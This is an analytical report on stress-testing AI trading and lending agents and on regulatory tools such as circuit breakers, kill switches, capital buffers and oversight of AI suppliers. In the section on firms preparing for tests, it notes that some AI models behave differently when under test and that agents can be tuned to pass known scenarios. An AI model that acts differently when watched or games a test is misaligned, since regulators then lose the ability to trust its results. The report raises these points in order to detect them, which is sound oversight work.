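In the rate-rise scenario, the price is down 6.5% after the first round, which triggers all three risk overlays. Each firm sells £1 billion in the second round and £0.5 billion in the third. Across all three rounds, the firms' trades lower the price by 8%, on top of the 3% fall from the rate rise. A one-round test would have missed that the rate rise is far more dangerous than the false headline. Firm C's different model helped after the false headline, but it could not stop C's overlay from selling after the rate rise.

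The regulator should then repeat the rate rise with three simple programs that have the same risk overlays but no AI. If those programs lower the price by 7%, the agents' judgement adds only one percentage point to the fall, and changing their models would do little good. The regulator should also rerun the test with square-root price impact, since the choice of impact formula can change the result more than the choice of agents.

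### Searching for the most harmful scenario

A regulator can also choose a harmful outcome and look for events that would cause it. Bank supervisors call this a reverse stress test. In the example, the regulator might search for the smallest shock that makes the three firms' trades lower the price by 10%.

The search could reveal combinations that nobody thought to include. A rate rise half as large might be enough if it came an hour after the false headline, because Firm C would already have spent its cash buying bonds. If the rate rise came first, C might still have cash when the headline appeared.

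An unrestricted search would probably find absurd scenarios, such as every bond losing 90% of its value. The regulator should therefore limit price moves to a severe but plausible range and use only news that a real outlet could publish. AI can also help search for scenarios. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026), which tests digital currencies, suggests that AI attackers can discover strategies a human designer might not anticipate, such as attacking when a system is weak.

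### Adapting the test to loans and deposits

To test lending agents, the regulator could give every bank's agent the same anonymised loan applications from past years, first with normal economic news and then with news of a recession. Comparing the two sets of approvals would show whether the banks would cut lending to the same people. Repayment records would also show where agents made the same mistakes, but only for applicants who received loans. Each round would represent a month or a quarter, so that defaults had time to affect later decisions.

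For agents that move cash, a tester could create 1,000 imaginary households, cut the interest rate at one bank and record how much money leaves and when. If 300 households have £20,000 each there and all their agents move it within ten minutes, the bank loses £6 million in deposits. To scale that result to the bank's real customers, the tester needs an estimate of how many use such agents, which surveys do not yet provide.

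### Random answers and rare mistakes

An AI agent may respond differently each time it is given the same scenario, and averaging its responses can hide large sales. Suppose an agent sells £4 billion in 30% of runs and nothing in the rest. Its average sale is £1.2 billion, an amount it never sells in any run. If two firms had such agents and their random choices were independent, both would sell in 9% of runs, for a total of £8 billion. A real test should therefore feed individual runs into the market model instead of the averages used in the three-firm example.

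Detecting rare behaviour requires many runs. If an agent makes a disastrous trade once in every 100 runs on average, a tester who runs the scenario 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With 300 runs, the chance drops to 5%. Testing 50 agents on 64 scenarios 300 times each would take 960,000 decisions. At a minute per decision, that would take 16 hours with 1,000 copies running at once, and each further round of trading would add another 16 hours.

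### Stand-ins for real agents

To save time, a regulator could replace most of the AI agents with simple programs that imitate them. *Stablecoin Design* reports that its language-model agents took 45–90 seconds per simulated period, compared with milliseconds for a conventional random simulation. For its large experiments, it used programs that reproduced the agents' typical behaviour at about a thousandth of the cost. It kept the real agents for a smaller trial and for discovering new scenarios.

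However, a stand-in can reproduce only behaviour that somebody has already measured. If the real agent has never faced a closed exchange, the stand-in has no reliable response to one. According to the paper, language models, unlike conventional simulations, can respond to the meaning of an event, distinguishing a minor software fix from an audit that finds missing money.

A regulator can check its imitations of firms' AI agents on scenarios it did not use to build them. If the real agents sell £3 billion after a rate rise and the imitations sell £2.9 billion, the imitations may be good enough for similar rate rises. If the gap grows as the scenarios become more extreme, the regulator should use the real agents for the most extreme ones. It could check Project Logos's research agents against a few firms' real agents in the same way.

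### Models that change after the test

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. A supplier may replace its model a month later, or a firm may rewrite its agent's instructions. Hansen and Lee found that a change of colours alone made one Claude model trade the wrong way every time but hardly affected its successor, so even an improvement to the model can make old results misleading.

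Regulators could run frequent checks with a small set of scenarios and repeat the full test only when the agents' responses change. In the three-firm example, an update to Model X would require new checks at both A and B. If a false headline led their agents to sell £4 billion in total before the update and £6 billion after it, the regulator would rerun the market simulation. Suppliers could make these checks easier by keeping the old version available for comparison and giving regulators early access to the new one.

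Frequent checks would still miss changes that appear only in unusual conditions. Firms could reduce that risk by applying an update to a small part of their portfolio first, though this would delay improvements and leave two versions of the agent running at once.

### Testing without exposing firms' strategies

Firms will not want competitors to learn their agents' instructions or holdings. They could keep the agents on their own computers, receive each scenario from the regulator and send back only the resulting orders. The regulator would combine the orders and return new prices for the next round. Inspectors could repeat some runs on site to check that a firm had not substituted a more cautious agent.

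With Kohli's secure aggregation method, the regulator would learn only the firms' combined figures. In the example, it could calculate the effective number of 1.6 without seeing any firm's orders.

This works less well with a few large firms than with the many thousands of clients in Kohli's simulations. With three firms, Firm A can subtract its own order from the total to get the combined orders of B and C. Random noise large enough to hide one firm's order would also make the total almost useless. For a small group of banks and funds, confidential reports to the regulator are probably better, as in the Bank of England's system-wide exercise. The regulator would publish only combined results, so that traders could not identify which firms would have to sell in a crisis and sell ahead of them.

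### Firms that prepare for the test

If firms know the scenarios in advance, they can train their agents to behave well in them without making the agents safer elsewhere. An agent might learn to hold its bonds after a rate rise of exactly one percentage point and still sell everything after a rise of 1.1 points. Regulators can change the numbers and wording of most scenarios each time, and keep a few unpublished ones the same to compare results from year to year. They could also follow the Bank of England's first system-wide exercise, which did not pass or fail firms, so that firms have less to gain from gaming the test.

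Famous crises make poor scenarios because a language model's training data probably covers them. An agent that recognises the March 2020 crash, for example, may buy because its training data shows that share prices soon recovered. The tester should change the dates, company names and sequence of events to make the crisis harder to recognise.

Preparing for the test could also make firms more alike. If every firm trained its agent on the regulator's published examples, the agents might learn the same response, much as a standard risk model could push funds towards the same forecast. A regulator could check whether the agents' responses become more correlated from one test to the next, even as each firm's own results improve.

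Some AI models behave differently when they are under test, so regulators should also compare the results with the agents' live trades.

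## Measures to limit synchronised trading and lending

If a stress test shows that AI agents would sell together, the best response depends on why they sell. Regulators have used trading halts and order limits for decades, but designed them for panics and faulty programs. Proposals to vary the agents' models or risk rules address the problem more directly, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from simulations.

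### How US trading halts work

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses or limits trading when prices move too far. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% rule applies.

US exchanges arrived at these thresholds by trial and error, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash and defined the thresholds in index points. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Prices dropped again when the market reopened, and a second halt closed it for the day. SEC staff thought the thresholds were far too low, and the exchanges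 raised the lowest one to 10%. The flash crash of 2010 then took the Dow down about 9% without causing a halt, so the exchanges lowered that threshold to 7%.

Individual shares have had trading halts since the 2010 flash crash. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, explain the current version. Each share must trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can sell it for less than $95. If the lowest offer falls to $95 and the sell orders at that price are not filled or withdrawn within 15 seconds, trading in the share stops everywhere for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

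Prices tended to return to the old band after a pause, which suggests that a brief shortage of buyers caused many of the falls. However, Moise and Flaherty used cancelled trades as a proxy for obvious mistakes and found no drop in them compared with a simpler rule that the bands replaced.

### August 2015: halts that got in the way

US share prices plunged as the market opened on 24 August 2015. The biggest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell as much as 7.8%, but the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, according to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Many shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, and the index still used their closing prices from the previous Friday. It therefore never showed the 7% fall that would have halted trading.

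The halts for individual securities took effect 1,278 times, and InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in exchange-traded products. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, linked the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of standing orders. The quarter of funds with the largest surges were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest.

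An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because arbitrageurs trade one against the other. They could not do this safely while many of the shares were not trading. NYSE Arca's limits on reopening prices also slowed the funds' recovery, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*. The official index included out-of-date prices that morning, so an AI agent that relied on it would have underestimated the fall. Stress tests should therefore include scenarios with out-of-date prices.

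### Does an approaching halt draw selling forward?

Suppose an investor plans to sell shares in the afternoon, and the index is already down 6.5%. Trading will halt if the fall reaches 7%, so the investor sells now to avoid having to wait. If enough investors do the same, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

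China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, and its regulator suspended it after four trading days. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the index hit the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it hit the second about one minute after trading resumed. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman says that the rule was not the main cause of the slump but did more harm than good.

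In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined second-by-second futures prices from those days. They found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a threshold, and found no such pattern in a comparison period without the rule. Ordinary volatility did not rise. More traders wanted to deal immediately, but the supply of standing orders did not grow to match. The record covers only four days, though, and traders were already nervous after a crash the previous summer.

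The US market hit its 7% threshold on four days in March 2020 but never reached the next one, at 13%. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed trading and that there was no magnet effect, because on all four days the index fell further after reopening but stopped short of 13%. These later falls provide little evidence about the pull of the 7% threshold itself, which would have acted before the halt. On three of the days, the halt came within six minutes of the opening, so investors had little time to rush to sell before it. The group was made up of exchanges and a financial industry regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so its members were largely judging their own rules.

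Other researchers disagree about the same four days. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, while the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back just before the halts. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined halts in individual securities and found that trading slowed near the threshold, whether or not the exchange disclosed the threshold.

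The distance to the threshold probably explains part of the disagreement. According to the Bank of Finland's research institute (BOFIT, 2016), China's rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer before it took effect. The S&P 500 had fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962. Investors have many more reasons to rush to trade when the market often approaches the threshold. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes basing halts on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. But agents with volatility targets might then rush to sell before volatility reached the limit.

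Nobody has tested whether AI agents sell ahead of a trading halt. They could easily learn the thresholds that trigger halts, and agents on the same model might sell at the same distance from a threshold. A tester could check this by running a falling-price scenario with and without a halt rule.

### Do prices settle after a pause?

The best evidence that pauses help comes from Tokyo, where the exchange sets its price limits in yen. A limit of ¥30, for example, is 3% of a ¥1,000 share but only 2% of a ¥1,500 share, so the same percentage fall may pause trading in one and not the other. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, used this arbitrary difference to estimate the effects of pauses, with data on 500 large companies from 2014 to 2021. Pauses lowered volatility afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders could still submit orders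 during a pause, and many placed orders against the initial move.

The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had been falling, particularly when the whole market was down. Synchronised selling by AI agents would create those conditions. Results from other markets are also less favourable. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found that US pauses helped traders work out the right price but left volatility higher and liquidity lower afterwards. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, found lower volatility but wider spreads in the EU. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more volatility when trading reopened after the market-wide halts of March 2020, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

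A trading halt should work best against a false headline, because people can check the story before trading resumes. It helps less when agents are following a volatility target, because volatility is still high when the market reopens and they still have to sell. A halt also helps only if it is triggered, and in Wang and Saxena's simulations the fake headline never triggered the US pause for large companies' shares.

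### Knight Capital and the limits on a single firm

Regulators also require firms to control their own trading programs. The US market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to automatically block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

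On 1 August 2012, with the rule in force, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because an obsolete program started trading. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's share orders to the market. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software activated the obsolete program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. An earlier change had disconnected the part that counted completed trades, so the program kept sending orders.

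In 45 minutes, Knight Capital's faulty order router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions built up, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block could have stopped the program almost immediately. Instead, staff looked for the fault while the servers kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old program too. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million,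 as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018, are more specific. Before an order leaves the firm, automatic checks must compare its price, value and volume with set limits. The firm must also cap the number of messages it sends and the number of times a strategy can trade before a person re-enables it. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. Britain kept these requirements when it left the EU.

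All of these controls suit AI agents because they do not depend on how an agent reaches its decisions. The pre-trade limits also count as prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's terms. The controls place little burden on honest traders, who only occasionally need approval for a large order. But the controls apply to one firm at a time. If 100 firms each have an agent that can sell up to £50 million an hour, together the agents can sell £5 billion an hour without breaking any firm's limit.

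### A market-wide switch for AI agents

In June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is exploring the question but has not proposed such a switch.

A kill switch for a specific AI model could stop every agent that runs on it, at all firms, while other investors kept trading. An ordinary circuit breaker stops everyone, while a single firm's kill switch stops only that firm's agents. Authorities would need to know which model generated each order, which today's trading records do not show. They would also have to decide within minutes whether the model was faulty, which is difficult because bad news and a faulty model can produce the same orders.

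Stopping the agents could also make a fall worse. Suppose AI agents want to sell £2 billion of shares and buy £3 billion, while everyone else wants to sell £4 billion and buy £2 billion. Planned sales exceed planned purchases by £1 billion. Switching off the agents would remove more buying than selling and widen the gap to £2 billion. Firms whose agents were halfway through a hedge would also keep risks they had meant to remove.

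A common fallback for a single faulty program is to let it close its positions but not open new ones. During a fire sale, that would permit the sales that cause the damage. A temporary cap on how fast agents can sell seems safer, because it still lets them buy. Kohli's simulated participation limit, which also capped purchases, reduced falls in bad weeks by about a third. Authorities would still have to set the cap carefully, since agents might rush to sell before it took effect.

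### Buffers based on stress-test results

Capital and liquidity buffers do not stop agents from acting alike. They let firms absorb losses and withdrawals without having to sell.

The Federal Reserve already uses stress test results to set capital requirements. A bank's stress capital buffer is roughly the largest fall in its capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A regulator could add the losses from a test of AI agents to this buffer. If an ordinary test lowered a bank's ratio by 3 percentage points and the agents' selling lowered it by another 0.5, the buffer before dividends would rise from 3% to 3.5%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would then need £500 million of extra capital.

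This method requires the bank that suffers the loss to hold the capital, but it may be better to require more capital from the firm that causes the loss. In the earlier fire-sale example, Firm C lost £0.36 billion because Firms A and B sold government bonds. If Firm A had held enough extra capital to avoid selling, Firm C would have lost about £0.14 billion.

A liquidity buffer works the same way for deposits. The bank in the earlier example planned for £1.25 billion of withdrawals in a month but could lose £4 billion in an afternoon if customers' agents moved together. Covering the difference would take another £2.75 billion of cash. If cash earned two percentage points less than loans, holding this extra cash would cost the bank £55 million a year and leave it with less to lend. Arranging in advance to borrow from the central bank against existing loans would be cheaper.

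Buffers suit banks because regulators already set their capital requirements, inspect their books and can order them to raise more capital. Most hedge funds have no comparable capital requirement, and many are based abroad. Regulators can still regulate some funds directly. After the 2022 gilt crisis, Ireland and Luxembourg, where most of the liability-driven funds are based, required them to be able to withstand a rise in yields of about three percentage points. Regulators can also act through the banks that lend to funds, for example by setting minimum haircuts, which limit how much the funds can borrow.

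A buffer will not help if an agent sells for a reason the buffer does not address, such as to meet a volatility target. Buffers also fail if firms refuse to use them in a crisis, which is one reason regulators need to say in advance when firms may draw on them.

### Slowing lending cuts and withdrawals

If AI agents at many banks restricted lending too much at once, regulators could lower the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks build up this extra capital in good times, and regulators can release it in a downturn to support lending. The Bank of England cut the UK buffer rate from 1% to zero in March 2020. The German evidence suggests that this could help, since banks cut lending more where capital charges rose. But releasing the buffer would not correct an agent that overestimated borrowers' credit risk. To limit the effect of such errors, a bank could require staff to approve any unusually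 large change, such as a cut to thousands of customers' card limits in one day.

Like trading halts, limits on withdrawals can make people rush to act before the limits take effect. Under a US rule from 2014, money market funds could charge fees or block withdrawals once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds close to that threshold. The SEC removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions in 2023. If a bank announced that it would slow agents' transfers once withdrawals reached a certain amount, the agents would have a reason to move money out before then. A permanent daily limit on what an agent can move without the customer's approval gives agents less reason to hurry, though it inconveniences customers every day.

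### What is prudent for one client

Varied models, varied risk rules and slower trades are all meant to help the market, but they may not suit a firm's own clients. Firms that manage other people's money usually have a legal duty to put those people first.

A limit on how many firms can use one model would reduce the damage if that model failed, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's result suggests that firms may not choose enough variety by themselves. But some firms would have to use a worse model. Suppose 2% of a bank's loans default with the best model and 2.2% with the next best. On £10 billion of loans, with 45% of each defaulted loan lost, using the next best model costs the bank an extra £9 million. The limit might not add much variety, because accurate models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. Requiring firms to have a tested backup model would protect against outages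 at a lower cost.

Varying the settings of risk rules was the most effective single remedy in Kohli's simulations, but it means that similar clients get different treatment. For example, suppose two clients each normally hold £60,000 of shares, and one client's agent aims for volatility of 10% while the other's aims for 14%. When volatility rises to 16%, the first agent cuts its client's shares to £37,500 and the second to £52,500. If the market then drops 20%, the second client loses £3,000 more than the first. That client could reasonably complain if the firm had chosen 14% only to keep the two agents from selling together. Firms can avoid much of this problem by varying the day on which agents check volatility, or the period over which they measure it, without changing the client's long-run level of risk.

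Slower execution has a more visible cost. If an agent sells a fifth of a £100,000 holding each day while the price falls by 2% of its starting level a day, the client receives about £4,000 less than if the agent had sold everything at the start. However, nobody gets the starting price if thousands of agents sell at once. Clients as a group can do better by selling slowly, but each one does best by selling quickly while the others wait. A voluntary standard would therefore be hard to sustain, and a compulsory one would need an exception for clients who urgently need cash.

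The case for disclosing mechanical selling rests on Gennotte and Leland's argument that buyers return sooner when they know a sale was not prompted by bad news. Publishing one fund's selling rule would encourage other traders to sell before it, at its clients' expense. A regulator could instead collect all firms' fixed limits and publish the total sales they would force, such as £12 billion after a 10% fall in prices, though even this would help speculators somewhat. The CFTC already publishes weekly totals of futures positions by type of trader.

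### Powers over critical suppliers

Financial regulators in Britain and the EU can now oversee some technology companies directly. In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. Under rules in force since January 2025, those suppliers must report serious incidents, test their ability to keep services running and give regulators information. Regulators can order a supplier to act and, as a last resort, restrict its services to financial firms. The Treasury can designate AI developers as well as cloud companies as critical, but it had not designated any supplier by April 2026.

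The EU has moved faster. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and in November 2025 European regulators published a first list of 19 critical suppliers. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The lead regulator can inspect a supplier, make recommendations and fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to cooperate.

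Both sets of rules deal with outages, cyberattacks and other disruptions. They could cover a faulty model update, but would not cover a model that works as designed and leads a hundred firms to sell the same bond. Regulators could make more use of the rules by requiring notice before a supplier replaces a model that many trading agents use. But the burden might drive smaller suppliers out of finance, leaving firms with fewer models to choose from.

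### Matching measures to causes

| Measure | Cause it addresses | What it misses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Fast falls, especially after false news | Risk rules that still require sales after the halt | Mixed, and better for single shares than for whole markets |
| Pre-trade limits and firms' kill switches | One faulty agent | Many agents that each stay within their limits | Strong for single-firm errors such as Knight's |
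| Market-wide switch for AI agents | A fault in a model that many firms use | Lost buying when agents stop | None |
| Capital and liquidity buffers | Forced sales after losses, sudden withdrawals | Sales due to volatility rules or shared views | Fire-sale models and the 2022 gilt crisis |
| Release of bank capital in a downturn | Lending cuts due to rising capital charges | Agents that misjudge borrowers | Indirect, from German loans |
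| More varied models | Errors or outages at one supplier | Shared news and shared risk rules | Simulations |
| Varied risk settings | Volatility rules that take effect together | False information that reaches every agent | One set of simulations |
| Slower execution | Large sales that set off further sales | A signal that lasts for days | Simulations and models of bank leverage |
| Disclosure of forced selling | Buyers who mistake forced sales for bad news | A shortage of investors with cash | Theory |
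| Oversight of critical suppliers | Outages and faulty updates | Working models that give every firm the same advice | Too new to judge |
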